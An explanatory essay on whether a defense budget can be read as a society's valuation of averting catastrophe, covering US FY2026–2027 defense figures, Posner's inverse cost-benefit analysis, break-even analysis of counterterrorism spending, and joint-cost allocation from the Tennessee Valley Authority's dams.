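# Attributing Defense Budgets to the Catastrophes They Prevent

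## What would it mean to say that a defense budget prevents a catastrophe?

A defense budget is the money a government provides for its armed forces in a given year. Much of what it buys is never used in battle, and the usual argument for buying it anyway is that wars would come more often, or go worse, without it. The budget can then be read as a price. On this reasoning, a country that pays a trillion dollars a year to keep disaster away must value avoiding disaster at a trillion dollars a year or more, and that figure can be compared with what the country pays to avoid other disasters. Spending on AI safety, the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, looks very small in such a comparison.

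A military budget pays for many things, and only some of them bear on any particular catastrophe. Before the comparison can start, someone has to attribute part of the budget to one purpose, which means deciding how much of the money went toward preventing, say, a nuclear war. The United States is a natural test case because it has the world's largest military budget and publishes a great deal about it.

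### The size and layout of the US budget

For fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30, Congress provided $1,009.1 billion, according to the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The administration has asked for $1,450.0 billion for fiscal year 2027, an increase of 44 percent. Congress has not granted that sum. At the end of November it had yet to finish its annual spending bills, and a stopgap law was keeping the government open only through December 11 (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). Some $350 billion of the request also depends on a separate reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. By late August the House had passed a budget resolution with $60 billion for defense instead of the $350 billion, and the Senate had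 postponed a vote on a version that also had $60 billion, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The enacted figure is the better benchmark because it reflects what the country pays rather than what an administration would like it to pay.

Even that figure depends on what is counted. About $151.5 billion of it is the department's planned share for 2026 of a lump sum that Congress voted in July 2025 and that the department may commit at any time through fiscal 2029. Without that share, the 2026 budget is $857.6 billion. *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) gives a total for national defense of $1.05 trillion, counting both that share and the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons work. The $1.5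 trillion in headlines about 2027 comes from the White House's *Rebuilding Our Military Fact Sheet* (2026) and also covers national defense as a whole. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington nonprofit, divides it into $1.45 trillion for the military department, $42 billion for the Department of Energy and $12 billion for other agencies.

These boundaries matter more for some catastrophes than for others. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, one bill funds the armed forces and another funds nuclear weapons programs. An estimate of the cost of nuclear deterrence based only on the main defense bill would include the submarines and bombers but omit the warheads.

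The department's own tables divide the money in two ways, by type of expense and by military service.

| $ billions | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| **By type of expense** | | |
| Military personnel | 196.9 | 205.1 |
| Operation and maintenance | 354.8 | 430.6 |
| Procurement | 219.2 | 413.1 |
| Research, development, test and evaluation | 209.4 | 343.7 |
| Revolving and management funds | 4.2 | 26.3 |
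| Military construction and family housing | 24.6 | 31.3 |
| **By service** | | |
| Army | 203.7 | 252.3 |
| Navy, with the Marine Corps | 303.6 | 377.5 |
| Air Force, with the Space Force | 292.8 | 391.1 |
| Defense-wide | 208.9 | 429.1 |
| **Total** | **1,009.1** | **1,450.0** |

This layout helps a legislature control what the services buy and whom they pay, but it is little help in studying particular dangers because no row corresponds to nuclear war or to an invasion of an ally. Pay, operation and maintenance together took 55 percent of the 2026 funding and are the hardest to attribute, because the same mechanics, fuel and training hours serve whatever mission comes up.

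The department also presents its budget by theme, which comes closer to showing what the money is for. The themes for 2027 include $71.4 billion for the "nuclear enterprise," $102.2 billion for air power, and $53.6 billion for drones. But the themes overlap, so adding them up would count some dollars twice. The B-21 bomber appears under both the nuclear enterprise and air power, and $14.4 billion for defenses against drones also counts toward two headings. Some theme names also don't match what a reader would expect. The $2.3 billion for "homeland defense initiatives" goes to operations on the southern border, a National Guard deployment in Washington, D.C., and a Guard force for domestic incidents, while missile defense has its own headings.

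The Pacific Deterrence Initiative attaches a sum to a purpose and a place, but that sum is far less than the United States spends to deter China. The department requested $11.7 billion for it in 2027, under 1 percent of the total. By the department's own rules, the initiative leaves out routine activities, anything that addresses broader strategic threats, and anything that could easily move to another theater. A submarine that could sail from the Pacific to the Atlantic is therefore excluded, even if it might help deter China.

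### One bomber, several purposes

When the same spending produces several outputs, economists call them joint products. The joint products of a large military budget include deterrence of nuclear attack, deterrence of conventional attack, support for commitments to allies, defense of particular regions, employment and industrial capacity at home, and prestige.

The B-21 stealth bomber serves several purposes at once. It can carry nuclear and conventional weapons, and the Air Force plans to buy at least 100. The 2027 request includes $6.1 billion to develop and buy it. The Department of War describes it as a central part of the air leg of the nuclear triad, the land-based missiles, submarines and bombers that carry US nuclear weapons. It will also replace the B-1 and B-2 bombers, so it could strike an invasion fleet or an airfield in a conventional war. That makes it useful for defending a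 region and for persuading an ally that help would come. Its budget is part of the $756.8 billion for procurement and research that, according to the briefing slides in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026), "will create hundreds of thousands of jobs." The slides also list the bomber among the new weapons meant to secure American military dominance, a term that covers standing in the world as well as the ability to win wars.

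Prestige is the hardest of these to isolate. It has no line in the budget, and its effects are easy to confuse with those of deterrence. When the White House advertises that its request exceeds the Reagan buildup of the 1980s, the boast may impress voters, allies and adversaries at once, but only the effect on adversaries has much to do with preventing a war.

Other benefits have even less to do with catastrophe. A chapter on the economics of a strong military from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that broadly favors higher defense spending, lists cheaper shipping where navies keep sea lanes safe, lower interest rates for the leading military power, and civilian technologies that began as military research. After the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking merchant vessels in the Red Sea, the price of sending a container from Shanghai to Rotterdam reached five times its 2023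 average in July 2024. The chapter reasonably does not attribute those attacks to any weakness of the US Navy, but if naval patrols do keep shipping costs down in ordinary years, part of the Navy's budget pays for cheaper shipping.

Joint products have joint costs, which serve several purposes and would not disappear if only one were dropped. If the United States stopped delivering nuclear weapons by aircraft, it could cancel the Long Range Stand-Off Weapon, a nuclear cruise missile for bombers, and save the $1.5 billion in the 2027 budget request for it. It would still want most of its B-21 bombers for conventional strikes, so most of their cost would remain. The missile's cost can therefore be assigned to the nuclear mission with little dispute, but the two missions share the bomber's cost, and no fact about the aircraft determines how to divide it. Accountants can calculate a mission's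 incremental cost, which is what dropping it would save, or its stand-alone cost, which is what serving it alone would require, and the two may differ widely.

The department's list of nuclear modernization programs shows how much the choice can matter. The B-21 and the F-35A both serve nuclear and conventional missions, but the list includes the bomber's full $6.1 billion and only $22 million for the F-35A, which the United States and several NATO allies are also preparing for nuclear missions. That $22 million is far too little to buy even one fighter, and the budget counts F-35A purchases under air power instead.

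### What the money is supposed to change

A claim that defense spending prevents a catastrophe is a claim about what would have happened without the spending. "Without the spending" could mean no armed forces at all, forces a tenth smaller, or the same forces minus one weapon. Allies might spend more to fill the gap, and rivals might press their claims or relax. How much danger the budget removes depends on which of these alternatives it is compared with, and nobody can observe any of them.

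AEI gives an example in which the United States faces a 10 percent chance each year of a conflict that badly damages its economy if its military is weak, and a 2 percent chance if its military is strong. These probabilities are assumptions, and AEI concedes that economists have no good way to value a major war that did not happen. AEI uses each probability separately to ask how many such conflicts would have to occur before the country was spending too little. But the risk prevented by having the stronger military is the difference between the two probabilities, eight percentage points a year. The other two points are residual risk, which remains even with the spending in place.

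The same illustration shows the difference between average and marginal effects. The average effect is the total effect divided by the total dollars, and the marginal effect is what the last dollars add. Suppose the strong military costs $1 trillion a year, and that the first $500 billion cuts the yearly risk from 10 percent to 3 percent while the next $500 billion cuts it from 3 to 2 (invented figures again). Each percentage point of risk reduction then costs $125 billion on average but $500 billion at the margin. Someone deciding whether to add or cut a few billion dollars needs the marginal figure, but dividing the whole budget by its whole effect gives the average. The marginal effect can also be larger than the average, since a missile shield may do little until its last component is installed.

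Dollars can be compared with deaths by using the value of a statistical life, the sum that policymakers use for a risk reduction expected to save one life. In the United States it is about $10 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The figure summarizes how people trade money against small risks and doesn't put a price on any particular person. At that rate, the 2026 budget is equal in value to about 100,000 statistical lives. This doesn't establish how many lives the armed forces save, which could be that many in a typical year, a hundredth as many, or vastly more if they prevent one great war in a century.

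### Three unknowns

Using a country's defense budget to infer how much it values avoiding a catastrophe therefore depends on three unknowns: what share of the budget is attributable to preventing that catastrophe, how much that share reduces the risk, and whether the budget reflects a considered valuation at all.

The share is partly a matter of convention, as the bomber and the fighter show. Better accounts would narrow the range, because the public tables omit much of the relevant detail, but there would still be no single right way to divide costs that several missions have in common.

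How much more likely a nuclear war would be if the United States had half as many submarines is a matter of fact, though it is hard to determine. Analysts need the answer because they calculate the implied value of preventing a catastrophe by dividing the spending by the reduction in risk, so a tenfold error in the risk reduction produces a tenfold error in the value. Benjamin Zycher, an economist writing for the economics website Econlib, warns that defense spending does not necessarily provide protection, and that some of it may lower security by provoking others.

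The history of the 2027 request gives some reason to doubt that anybody weighed the cost against the danger. President Trump announced on January 7, 2026, that the military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, about three months before the department published its itemized overview. The Senate Appropriations Committee defends its own recommendation partly by noting that it comes to only 3.22 percent of national income, below the Cold War average. Share of income is a common yardstick, but as AEI observes, a country whose income grows by 10 percent does not necessarily need 10 percent more aircraft carriers. The administration wanted $350 billion through reconciliation, while the congressional resolutions included $60 billion. It is hard to believe that anyone's estimate of the danger of war differed by a factor of nearly six, and CSIS traces the dispute to the midterm elections,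 voter ID rules and the lack of offsetting cuts.

A round total can still rest on serious planning, and this request follows a National Defense Strategy that gives top priority to homeland defense and deterring China. But the department's summary of that strategy does not estimate the probability of any of the threats it ranks or the losses they would cause, so a reader cannot derive a valuation from it.

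Politics can also raise or lower the total. Contractors, defense workers and towns with military bases gain from spending whether or not it makes anyone safer, and Congress has strongly resisted closing bases. But according to Econlib, a governing majority has an incentive to spend too little on protection, which also covers people outside the majority, and more on benefits for its own supporters. Bases and contracts spread over many districts give legislators a private reason to vote for a public good. On that argument, a budget full of local favors might still be less than protection is worth to the people it covers, which is a reason to hesitate before subtracting whatever these groups extract and treating the rest as the price of safety.

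## How is a budget turned into an implied probability or a price per life?

Suppose that a budget does reflect a considered valuation. The arithmetic for extracting it is short. Money spent on prevention breaks even when

yearly cost = reduction in the yearly chance of the catastrophe × deaths it would cause × value of saving one life.

A budget alone doesn't determine both the reduction in risk and the value of a life, so an analyst has to assume one to solve for the other.

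### Posner's bioterrorism calculation

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, a 2004 book on dangers that could end civilization. He started with what the government already spent on preventing a disaster and worked out how likely the disaster would have to be for that amount to be right, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit analysis starts with the probability and works out how much prevention is worth.

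Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* recounts a talk in Washington in which one of Posner's examples was a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans. He valued each life at $7 million, which makes $700 trillion, and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending about $2 billion a year on research to avoid such an attack. Dividing $2 billion by $1 quadrillion gives an implied yearly probability of 1 in 500,000. Posner thought the true probability was much higher, so he concluded that the government was spending too little.

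The cost and the risk have to cover the same period. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. That averages 2,500 deaths a year, so planners should compare the yearly cost of protection with the harm from 2,500 deaths.

The budget implies a probability of 1 in 500,000 only if the money has a single purpose, it prevents the attack completely, and whoever set the budget chose it rationally.

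A single purpose means that all of the $2 billion goes toward stopping this one attack and that no other spending does. Neither assumption is likely to be true. Research on dangerous pathogens should also help against smaller attacks and natural epidemics, so only part of the $2 billion should be attributed to the plague. Reason, however, argues that Posner counted too little, leaving out intelligence and military operations against terrorists, biotechnology research at universities and companies, and the communications networks that would warn people of an attack. The magazine guesses that, with all of these included, the country was already spending as if the yearly probability were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. At a loss of $1 quadrillion, those odds correspond to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, a sum the magazine doesn't itemize. Governments and companies would have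 spent most of that money even if nobody had ever thought of bioterrorism, so attributing all of it to the plague surely makes the implied probability too high.

The conclusion depends on which spending is counted. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, the law professor Parson (2007) guesses that the probability of a catastrophic attack is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year. That is 50 to 5,000 times the probability Posner derived from the research budget, but it overlaps with the range in Reason. Climate change is a closer case. Posner put the US loss from abrupt warming at about $67 trillion and counted only the roughly $2 billion a year that the government spent on climate science. The implied probability is 1 in 39,000 a year, though an arithmetic error in the book made it 1 in 388,000. Parson counted another $3 billion for climate technology and assumed the catastrophe would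 come a few decades later, which raised the figure to about 1 in 10,000. That lies within the range he draws from expert surveys and other evidence, so on his count the spending might have been about right.

The assumption of complete prevention is just as doubtful. If the $2 billion removes half of the risk, the starting probability has to be 1 in 250,000 to justify it, and if it removes 1 percent, 1 in 5,000. Posner also compared his result with the risk that remained while the government was already spending the $2 billion, but the money pays for the risk it removes. Parson notes that Posner gave a single rough probability for each catastrophe and never mentioned how existing efforts might be lowering it.

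Only some uses of these calculations require assuming that the budget is rational. Posner didn't need this assumption because he was trying to show that the budget was wrong. But interpreting 1 in 500,000 as the government's own belief about bioterrorism does require it, as does interpreting a defense budget as the price a society puts on avoiding war.

The implied probability depends on the size of the loss, which is partly a choice. Without the $300 trillion for suffering, the implied probability becomes 1 in 350,000. Posner also proposed dividing the value of a life by 100 when the risk of death is below one in a million, which multiplies the implied probability by 100. Parson calls this Posner's strangest proposal and finds none of the arguments for it persuasive.

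### Break-even analysis of homeland security

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, put the missing term for partial prevention into the formula. They studied the growth in US spending on domestic counterterrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, compute the rate of attacks at which the spending would just pay for itself:

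attacks per year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed).

When the result is well below one, it is a break-even probability. This method, break-even analysis, differs from Posner's mainly in making the effectiveness of the spending explicit.

They put the increase at $75 billion a year: $50 billion at federal agencies, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments. This leaves out private security spending, passengers' time in airport lines, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public removed 50 percent of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45 percentage points, which they considered generous. Their high estimate for the cost of a small successful bombing, like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, was $100 million. At that cost, the spending would break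 even if 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day, would otherwise have succeeded ($75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45)).

*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) extended the calculation to a range of attacks and assumptions about effectiveness. The table shows how many attacks a year would have to occur, without any counterterrorism measures, for $75 billion of spending to break even.

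| Type of attack | Loss per attack | If 10% of risk removed | If 50% removed | If 100% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | $100 million | 7,500 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 1,500 | 300 | 150 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 150 | 30 | 15 |
| September 11, 2001 | $200 billion | 3.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
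| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

At 50 percent effectiveness, Mueller and Stewart's preferred assumption, the country would have to face a Boston bombing almost every day, or three September 11 attacks every four years, for the spending to break even. They find this rate implausibly high. In the twelve years after 2001, they count 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or carried out violence in the United States, with 19 deaths in all. Posner used nearly the same method but reached the opposite verdict, because he thought the break-even probability was too low to believe.

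The last row of the table is the weak point in Mueller and Stewart's case. One nuclear explosion in Manhattan every 33 years would justify the whole increase, so their conclusion depends on such attacks being much rarer than that, and they do judge them very unlikely. In the 2011 paper they add that anyone who disagrees should pay for measures against nuclear terrorism in particular, instead of spending tens of billions of dollars on general protection. This seems right, because a catastrophe can justify spending only if the spending helps prevent it. Each column applies one percentage to every kind of attack, but there is no reason to expect the same $75 billion to remove half the risk of a shooting and also half the risk of a nuclear bomb.

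A budget total can also combine good purchases with bad ones. The FBI spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that removes 90 percent of the risk, preventing one September 11-scale attack every 60 years would justify the cost, a rate that Mueller and Stewart concede some readers will find plausible. If it removes only 50 percent, the required number of attacks nearly doubles. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's program, but Mueller and Stewart judge their added effect negligible. They also cite a RAND study of shopping centers, in which asking people to report suspicious packages cut the risk by 60 percent, while searching bags at the entrances, a much costlier measure, cut it by 15 percent.

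The same data can yield a price per life. In a paper on federal homeland security spending, Stewart and Mueller divided the increase since 2001 by the number of lives it might be expected to save. They got between $64 million and $600 million per life, compared with a regulatory goal of $1 million to $10 million. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) instead starts with a value of $15 million per life, taken from a study for the Department of Homeland Security. At that value, the $72 billion the government spent in 2016 would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year. Islamist extremists had been killing about seven people a year in the United States.

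Comparing 4,800 deaths with seven is somewhat unfair, because the seven occurred with the spending in place, while the 4,800 are deaths that would have occurred without it. Mueller and Stewart try to account for this by examining plots that failed. They argue that even if every exposed plot had succeeded, the damage would have fallen far short of the break-even level. An analyst of nuclear deterrence can't make the same check, because there is no comparable list of foiled nuclear wars.

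### The last dollar and the other things it buys

Parson's main criticism is that Posner compared totals instead of margins. Posner's method comes from Judge Learned Hand's rule in a 1947 negligence case, under which a party should be liable for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. Hand didn't make clear whether he meant total or marginal effects. Posner had pointed out in 1972 that the rule leads to the right amount of care when courts apply it to marginal effects, but his inverse method divides the whole budget by the whole loss.

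Parson shows what difference this makes with a simple formula. Let *E* be yearly spending, *L* the loss from the catastrophe and *P* its yearly probability, and assume that *P* = *k* × *E*^(−*a*). The constant *k* sets the scale of the danger. The exponent *a* is an elasticity, meaning that 1 percent more spending lowers the probability by about *a* percent. A society that wants the lowest sum of spending and expected loss minimizes *E* + *P* × *L*, and at the minimum

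*E* ÷ *L* = *a* × *P*.

Posner's ratio therefore equals the probability only when *a* is exactly 1. If *a* is 0.02, so that doubling the budget would cut the probability by 1.4 percent, then $2 billion a year is the optimal response to a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 quadrillion. A small budget may thus reflect ineffective tools as easily as a low estimate of the danger. Parson observes that if nothing works, the right amount to spend is zero, however terrible the catastrophe. If a cheap measure could remove the danger entirely, the right budget would also be far below the expected loss.

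He still tolerates the method as a rough guide, because Posner used it only to compare numbers that were orders of magnitude apart. His other objection is harder to fix with a formula, because much of the response to bioterrorism would consist of police powers, limits on research and restrictions on civil liberties, whose costs would not appear in any budget.

A defense budget needs a further term, for the other things the money buys. Let *B* be the budget, *P*(*B*) the yearly chance of the catastrophe at that budget, *V* the value of averting it, and *O*(*B*) the dollar value of all the other outputs. The country's net benefit is *O*(*B*) − *P*(*B*) × *V* − *B*. If the country has chosen the budget that makes this as large as possible, one more dollar would bring in exactly a dollar's worth of benefits. So at the chosen budget

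(*V* × risk removed by the last dollar) + (value of the other outputs of that dollar) = 1.

Solving for the value of averting the catastrophe gives

*V* = (1 − value of the other outputs of the last dollar) ÷ (risk removed by the last dollar).

An analyst who treats the budget as having a single purpose divides 1 by the risk removed, without first subtracting the value of the budget's other outputs. The result is too high whenever those outputs are worth something, so it is an upper bound.

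For example, suppose that the last $10 billion of a yearly budget lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people by 1 in 100,000. That spending saves 1,000 lives a year on average, so the single-purpose price is $10 million per life, which happens to match the usual US value of a statistical life. Now suppose that deterring smaller wars, reassuring allies and other benefits are worth $9 billion. Only $1 billion is then attributed to preventing the catastrophe, and the implied value falls to $1 million per life. As the share covered by other benefits approaches 100 percent, small changes in it have a large proportional effect on the implied value, which is $2 million at 80 percent, $500,000 at 95 percent and zero at 100 percent.

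If a life is valued at $10 million, the same condition gives an implied reduction in risk. The last $10 billion has to lower the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 if prevention is its only purpose, but by 1 in a million if its other outputs are worth $9 billion.

The upper bound assumes that the risk reduction is known and that the spending's other effects are positive on balance. If the last $10 billion cuts the risk by only 1 in a million, the single-purpose price becomes $100 million per life. If the original risk estimate is right but the spending provokes rivals in ways that do $1 billion of harm elsewhere, the country must value each life saved at $11 million or more for the purchase to be worthwhile, above the single-purpose price of $10 million.

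The bound also doesn't apply to the budget as a whole. A country that prefers its entire budget to having none shows only that the total benefits are worth at least the total cost. If the budget's only purpose were to prevent the catastrophe, that cost would be a minimum for the value of prevention, which is how a trillion-dollar budget becomes a trillion-dollar valuation. Other benefits lower that minimum. If a $1 trillion budget also provides other benefits worth $900 billion, the country has shown only that it values preventing the catastrophe at $100 billion a year or more. Dividing the full $1 trillion by the lives saved then gives neither a maximum nor a minimum for the value the country places on a life.

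### Several catastrophes at once

A defense budget also buys protection against other catastrophes. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that analysts cannot value protection against each catastrophe separately and add up the results. They measure the value of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of its consumption that a society would permanently give up to eliminate the danger.

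Their simplest example has two catastrophes that are certain to strike at a future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption at that date, so both together would leave a quarter. Consumption today is 1. The example assumes that a lost dollar hurts more when people are poorer, so it measures total harm as 1 divided by consumption today plus 1 divided by consumption later. If society averts neither, the harm is 1 + 4 = 5. Averting one at no cost would reduce it to 1 + 2 = 3, and averting both would reduce it to 2. Giving up 40 percent of consumption in both periods raises a harm of 3 back to 5, since 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5, so society would pay at most 40 percent to avert one catastrophe. By the same reasoning, it would pay at most 60 percent to avert both, less than the 80 percent obtained by adding the two separate values.

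If averting either of two catastrophes costs 35 percent of consumption and is worth 40 percent, each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own. But averting both leaves a harm of 4.73, compared with 4.62 for averting only one, so society does best by averting one and living with the other. Paying to avert the first leaves people with less to consume, so a further sacrifice hurts them more.

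The value of averting one catastrophe also depends on which others remain. Society would have paid only 33 percent to avert the first catastrophe if the second had never existed. The second would make people poorer, so they would place a higher value on what they could lose in the first. A value inferred from one country's budget at one time therefore reflects the dangers that country faced then, and may not apply elsewhere.

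With more catastrophes, even dealing with the worst one first may be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes. If society could avert only one, it should choose the first, but the best plan overall is to avert the second and third and leave the first alone. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), a summary for general readers, describes their example with seven catastrophes. Society would be willing to pay to avert each one in isolation but should avert only five. Climate change, the most damaging, is one of the two it should accept, because Martin and Pindyck assumed it was relatively unlikely. Their inputs were rough guesses, so the example illustrates the method and is not a guide to climate policy.

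How much this matters depends on the size of the decision. Martin and Pindyck find that the ordinary rule works well when projects are small compared with the economy and not too numerous. The last $10 billion of a US defense budget is small in that sense, so the condition for the last dollar still holds, provided that *V* reflects the other dangers in the background. Nuclear deterrence as a whole is not small, so the rule can't be relied on to value it. The value of protection is also not proportional to the share of the danger it removes. In Martin and Pindyck's main model, with the same attitude to losses as in the example above, a society that would give up 40 percent of its consumption to eliminate a danger would give up 25 percent to halve it.

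The same framework can value a policy that works against two catastrophes at once. Martin and Pindyck, for instance, treat nuclear and biological terrorism as a single danger that takes one form or the other, which gives a single willingness to pay for removing both. This method can value a force that deters several kinds of war, but it can't divide that value among them. In the two-catastrophe example, protection against both is worth 60 percent of consumption. Although the two catastrophes are identical, the analyst attributes 40 percentage points to whichever is counted first and 20 to the other.

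### Whether a bargained budget reveals a valuation

The condition for the last dollar describes a single chooser who weighs benefits against costs. One way to test whether a real budget was set in anything like this way is to look for the estimates such a chooser would need. Mueller and Stewart searched Department of Homeland Security documents for their 2011 paper and found one published figure for risk reduction. For the likelihood of an attack, they found only words such as "high" and "persistent." The department had often rated potential targets by adding a score of up to 80 points for vulnerability and consequences to a score of up to 20 for likelihood. A target that nobody will ever attack can therefore outrank one that terrorists are certain to attack. In 2010, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that none of the department's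 methods for analyzing terrorism risk was yet adequate to support its decisions, although it praised the methods for natural disasters.

Economists can fairly reply that shoppers don't calculate either, yet their purchases still reveal what they want. Similarly, a legislature might behave as if it had weighed the risks even though nobody wrote the numbers down.

If budgets reflect the value a government places on a life, the price it pays to save one should be roughly consistent across dangers, but it doesn't appear to be. By the figures in Parson's review, a two-kilometer asteroid has about a 1 in 250,000 chance of striking the Earth each year and might kill 1.5 billion people, which averages to 6,000 deaths a year worldwide. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on the problem. Even if that money removed only a thousandth of the danger, it would have saved lives at about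 $670,000 each, roughly a hundredth of the lowest price that Stewart and Mueller found for homeland security. Some of the gap may come from bad guesses about effectiveness, or from giving less weight to deaths abroad. The rest means that the government valued a life very differently from one danger to another, or that these budgets did not reflect such a value.

Bailey reports in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* that the economist William Nordhaus took the small asteroid budget as a sign of how little people will pay to avoid remote disasters. Posner took it as a sign of neglect. They disagree about whether to treat the budget as a considered choice, so the budget itself cannot settle which of them is right.

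Bargaining would distort the implied price per life even if every legislator calculated carefully. Suppose two blocs both value a life at $10 million and care only about a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. One believes that the last $10 billion in the budget lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe by 1 in 50,000, and the other believes 1 in 200,000. The first bloc thinks that money is worth $20 billion and wants to spend more, while the second thinks it is worth $5 billion and wants to spend less. If they compromise on a budget that includes the $10 billion, an analyst who uses the first bloc's estimate will report a price of $5 million per life, and one who uses the second's will report $20 million, although both blocs value a life at $10 million.

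If legislators voted only on the size of the budget, and each preferred sizes closer to a personal ideal, the median member's ideal would defeat any alternative, and the condition for the last dollar would hold for that member. But Congress votes on packages, and its members trade support across unrelated subjects. In the reconciliation dispute over the 2027 request, the larger sum brings the total to $1,450 billion and the smaller one to $1,160 billion. An analyst who divided each total by the same reduction in risk would conclude that the country valued safety 25 percent more with the larger budget.

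Legislators also have a personal reason to err toward spending too much on security. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who points out that a politician who supports more security spending can never be proven wrong, while one who opposes it will be blamed for any later attack.

A bargained budget shows that a majority preferred the package to the available alternatives. To infer how much that majority valued preventing one catastrophe, an analyst would also need to know how much it valued everything else in the package. Break-even analysis avoids this problem if the analyst uses it to check a budget against an outside estimate of the danger, as Posner did and as Mueller and Stewart did. For example, at $10 million per life and with no other benefits, the disputed $290 billion would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by about 1 in 3,400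 for the year to break even. If other benefits were worth nine tenths of the money, a reduction of 1 in 34,000 would be enough.

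## Can the cost of a force that serves several purposes be divided?

The problem of dividing joint costs is much older than the B-21. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation whose dams made the Tennessee River navigable, controlled its floods and generated electricity. Dams that did all three cost less than separate systems would have, but much of the concrete served all three purposes, so its cost couldn't be traced to any one of them. The law, now in Title 16 (Conservation) of the US Code, still required the TVA's board to decide how much of the cost to charge to flood control, navigation, fertilizer, national defense and power.

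How the board divided the dams' costs affected the price of electricity, because the TVA had to sell its surplus power for more than it cost to produce. Electricity customers didn't have to cover any costs that the board charged to navigation. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, a government review of the dams' costs and benefits, the TVA investigated many allocation methods and issued seven reports on the results.

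The TVA said it divided joint costs by judgment, not by any one formula. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, recounts that J. S. Ransmeier, in a 1942 study of the TVA, compared this to a "trance method" of valuation. Ransmeier found that the TVA actually used a formula and then rounded the results. In 1945 the formula assigned 30.16 percent of the joint cost of 16 dams to navigation, 29.53 percent to flood control and 40.31 percent to power, and the TVA charged them 30, 30 and 40 percent.

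### Upper and lower limits

Young gives estimates, based on TVA data, of what it would have cost to serve each combination of purposes.

| Purposes served | Cost, $ millions |
|---|---|
| Navigation | 163.5 |
| Flood control | 140.8 |
| Power | 250.1 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301.6 |
| Navigation and power | 378.8 |
| Flood control and power | 367.4 |
| All three | 412.6 |

Power's stand-alone cost is $250.1 million. Its incremental cost is $111.0 million, the difference between the $412.6 million for all three purposes and the $301.6 million for the other two. The incremental costs of the three purposes add up to $190.0 million. The other $222.6 million, more than half of the total, is joint cost.

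Ransmeier proposed that no purpose or group of purposes should be charged more than it would cost to serve on its own. Game theorists later gave the name "core" to the set of divisions that meet this condition and cover the whole cost. In the core for the TVA's dams, power's share of the cost can be anything from $111.0 million to $250.1 million.

A simplified military budget works the same way. Suppose a nuclear force alone would cost $40 billion a year, a conventional force alone $90 billion, and a combined force $100 billion. The combined budget could consist of $10 billion for things only the nuclear mission needs, such as warheads, $60 billion for things only the conventional mission needs, such as tanks, and $30 billion for bombers, bases and communications that either mission would need in full.

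The nuclear mission's share can't exceed its stand-alone cost of $40 billion. The conventional mission's share can't exceed $90 billion, which leaves at least $10 billion of the $100 billion total for the nuclear mission, exactly its incremental cost. The nuclear share can therefore be anywhere from $10 billion to $40 billion. If it were $45 billion, the conventional share would be $55 billion, less than the $60 billion the conventional mission adds to the total, so the nuclear mission would be subsidizing the conventional one.

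Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, give two justifications for these limits. The first is that a party charged more than its stand-alone cost could refuse to cooperate. In their study of Swedish towns planning a shared water supply, such a town could build its own waterworks instead. The second is that no party should subsidize another, which applies even when the parties have no choice about cooperating. Only the second justification carries over to a defense budget, because a nuclear mission is not a party that can choose to leave the Air Force.

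With two purposes, the core contains at least one division whenever the combined force costs no more than two separate ones. With three or more, the core can be empty. In an example from Young, with the units changed to billions of dollars, each of three missions would cost $6 billion alone, any two together $7 billion, and all three $11 billion. One force for all three is still the cheapest arrangement. But a division in the core can charge each pair at most $7 billion. Adding up the three pairs counts every mission twice, so the three missions together can be charged at most half of $21 billion, or $10.5 billion. That is $500 million less than the force costs, so any division that covers the full cost charges some pair more than it would cost alone.

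Finding the core also takes a lot of information. The 18 towns in the Swedish study could form 262,143 combinations, so Young and colleagues merged the towns into six groups. For a defense budget with six joint products, from nuclear deterrence to prestige, an analyst would have to estimate the cost of 63 combinations, including a force that provides only prestige.

### Rules that choose a single number

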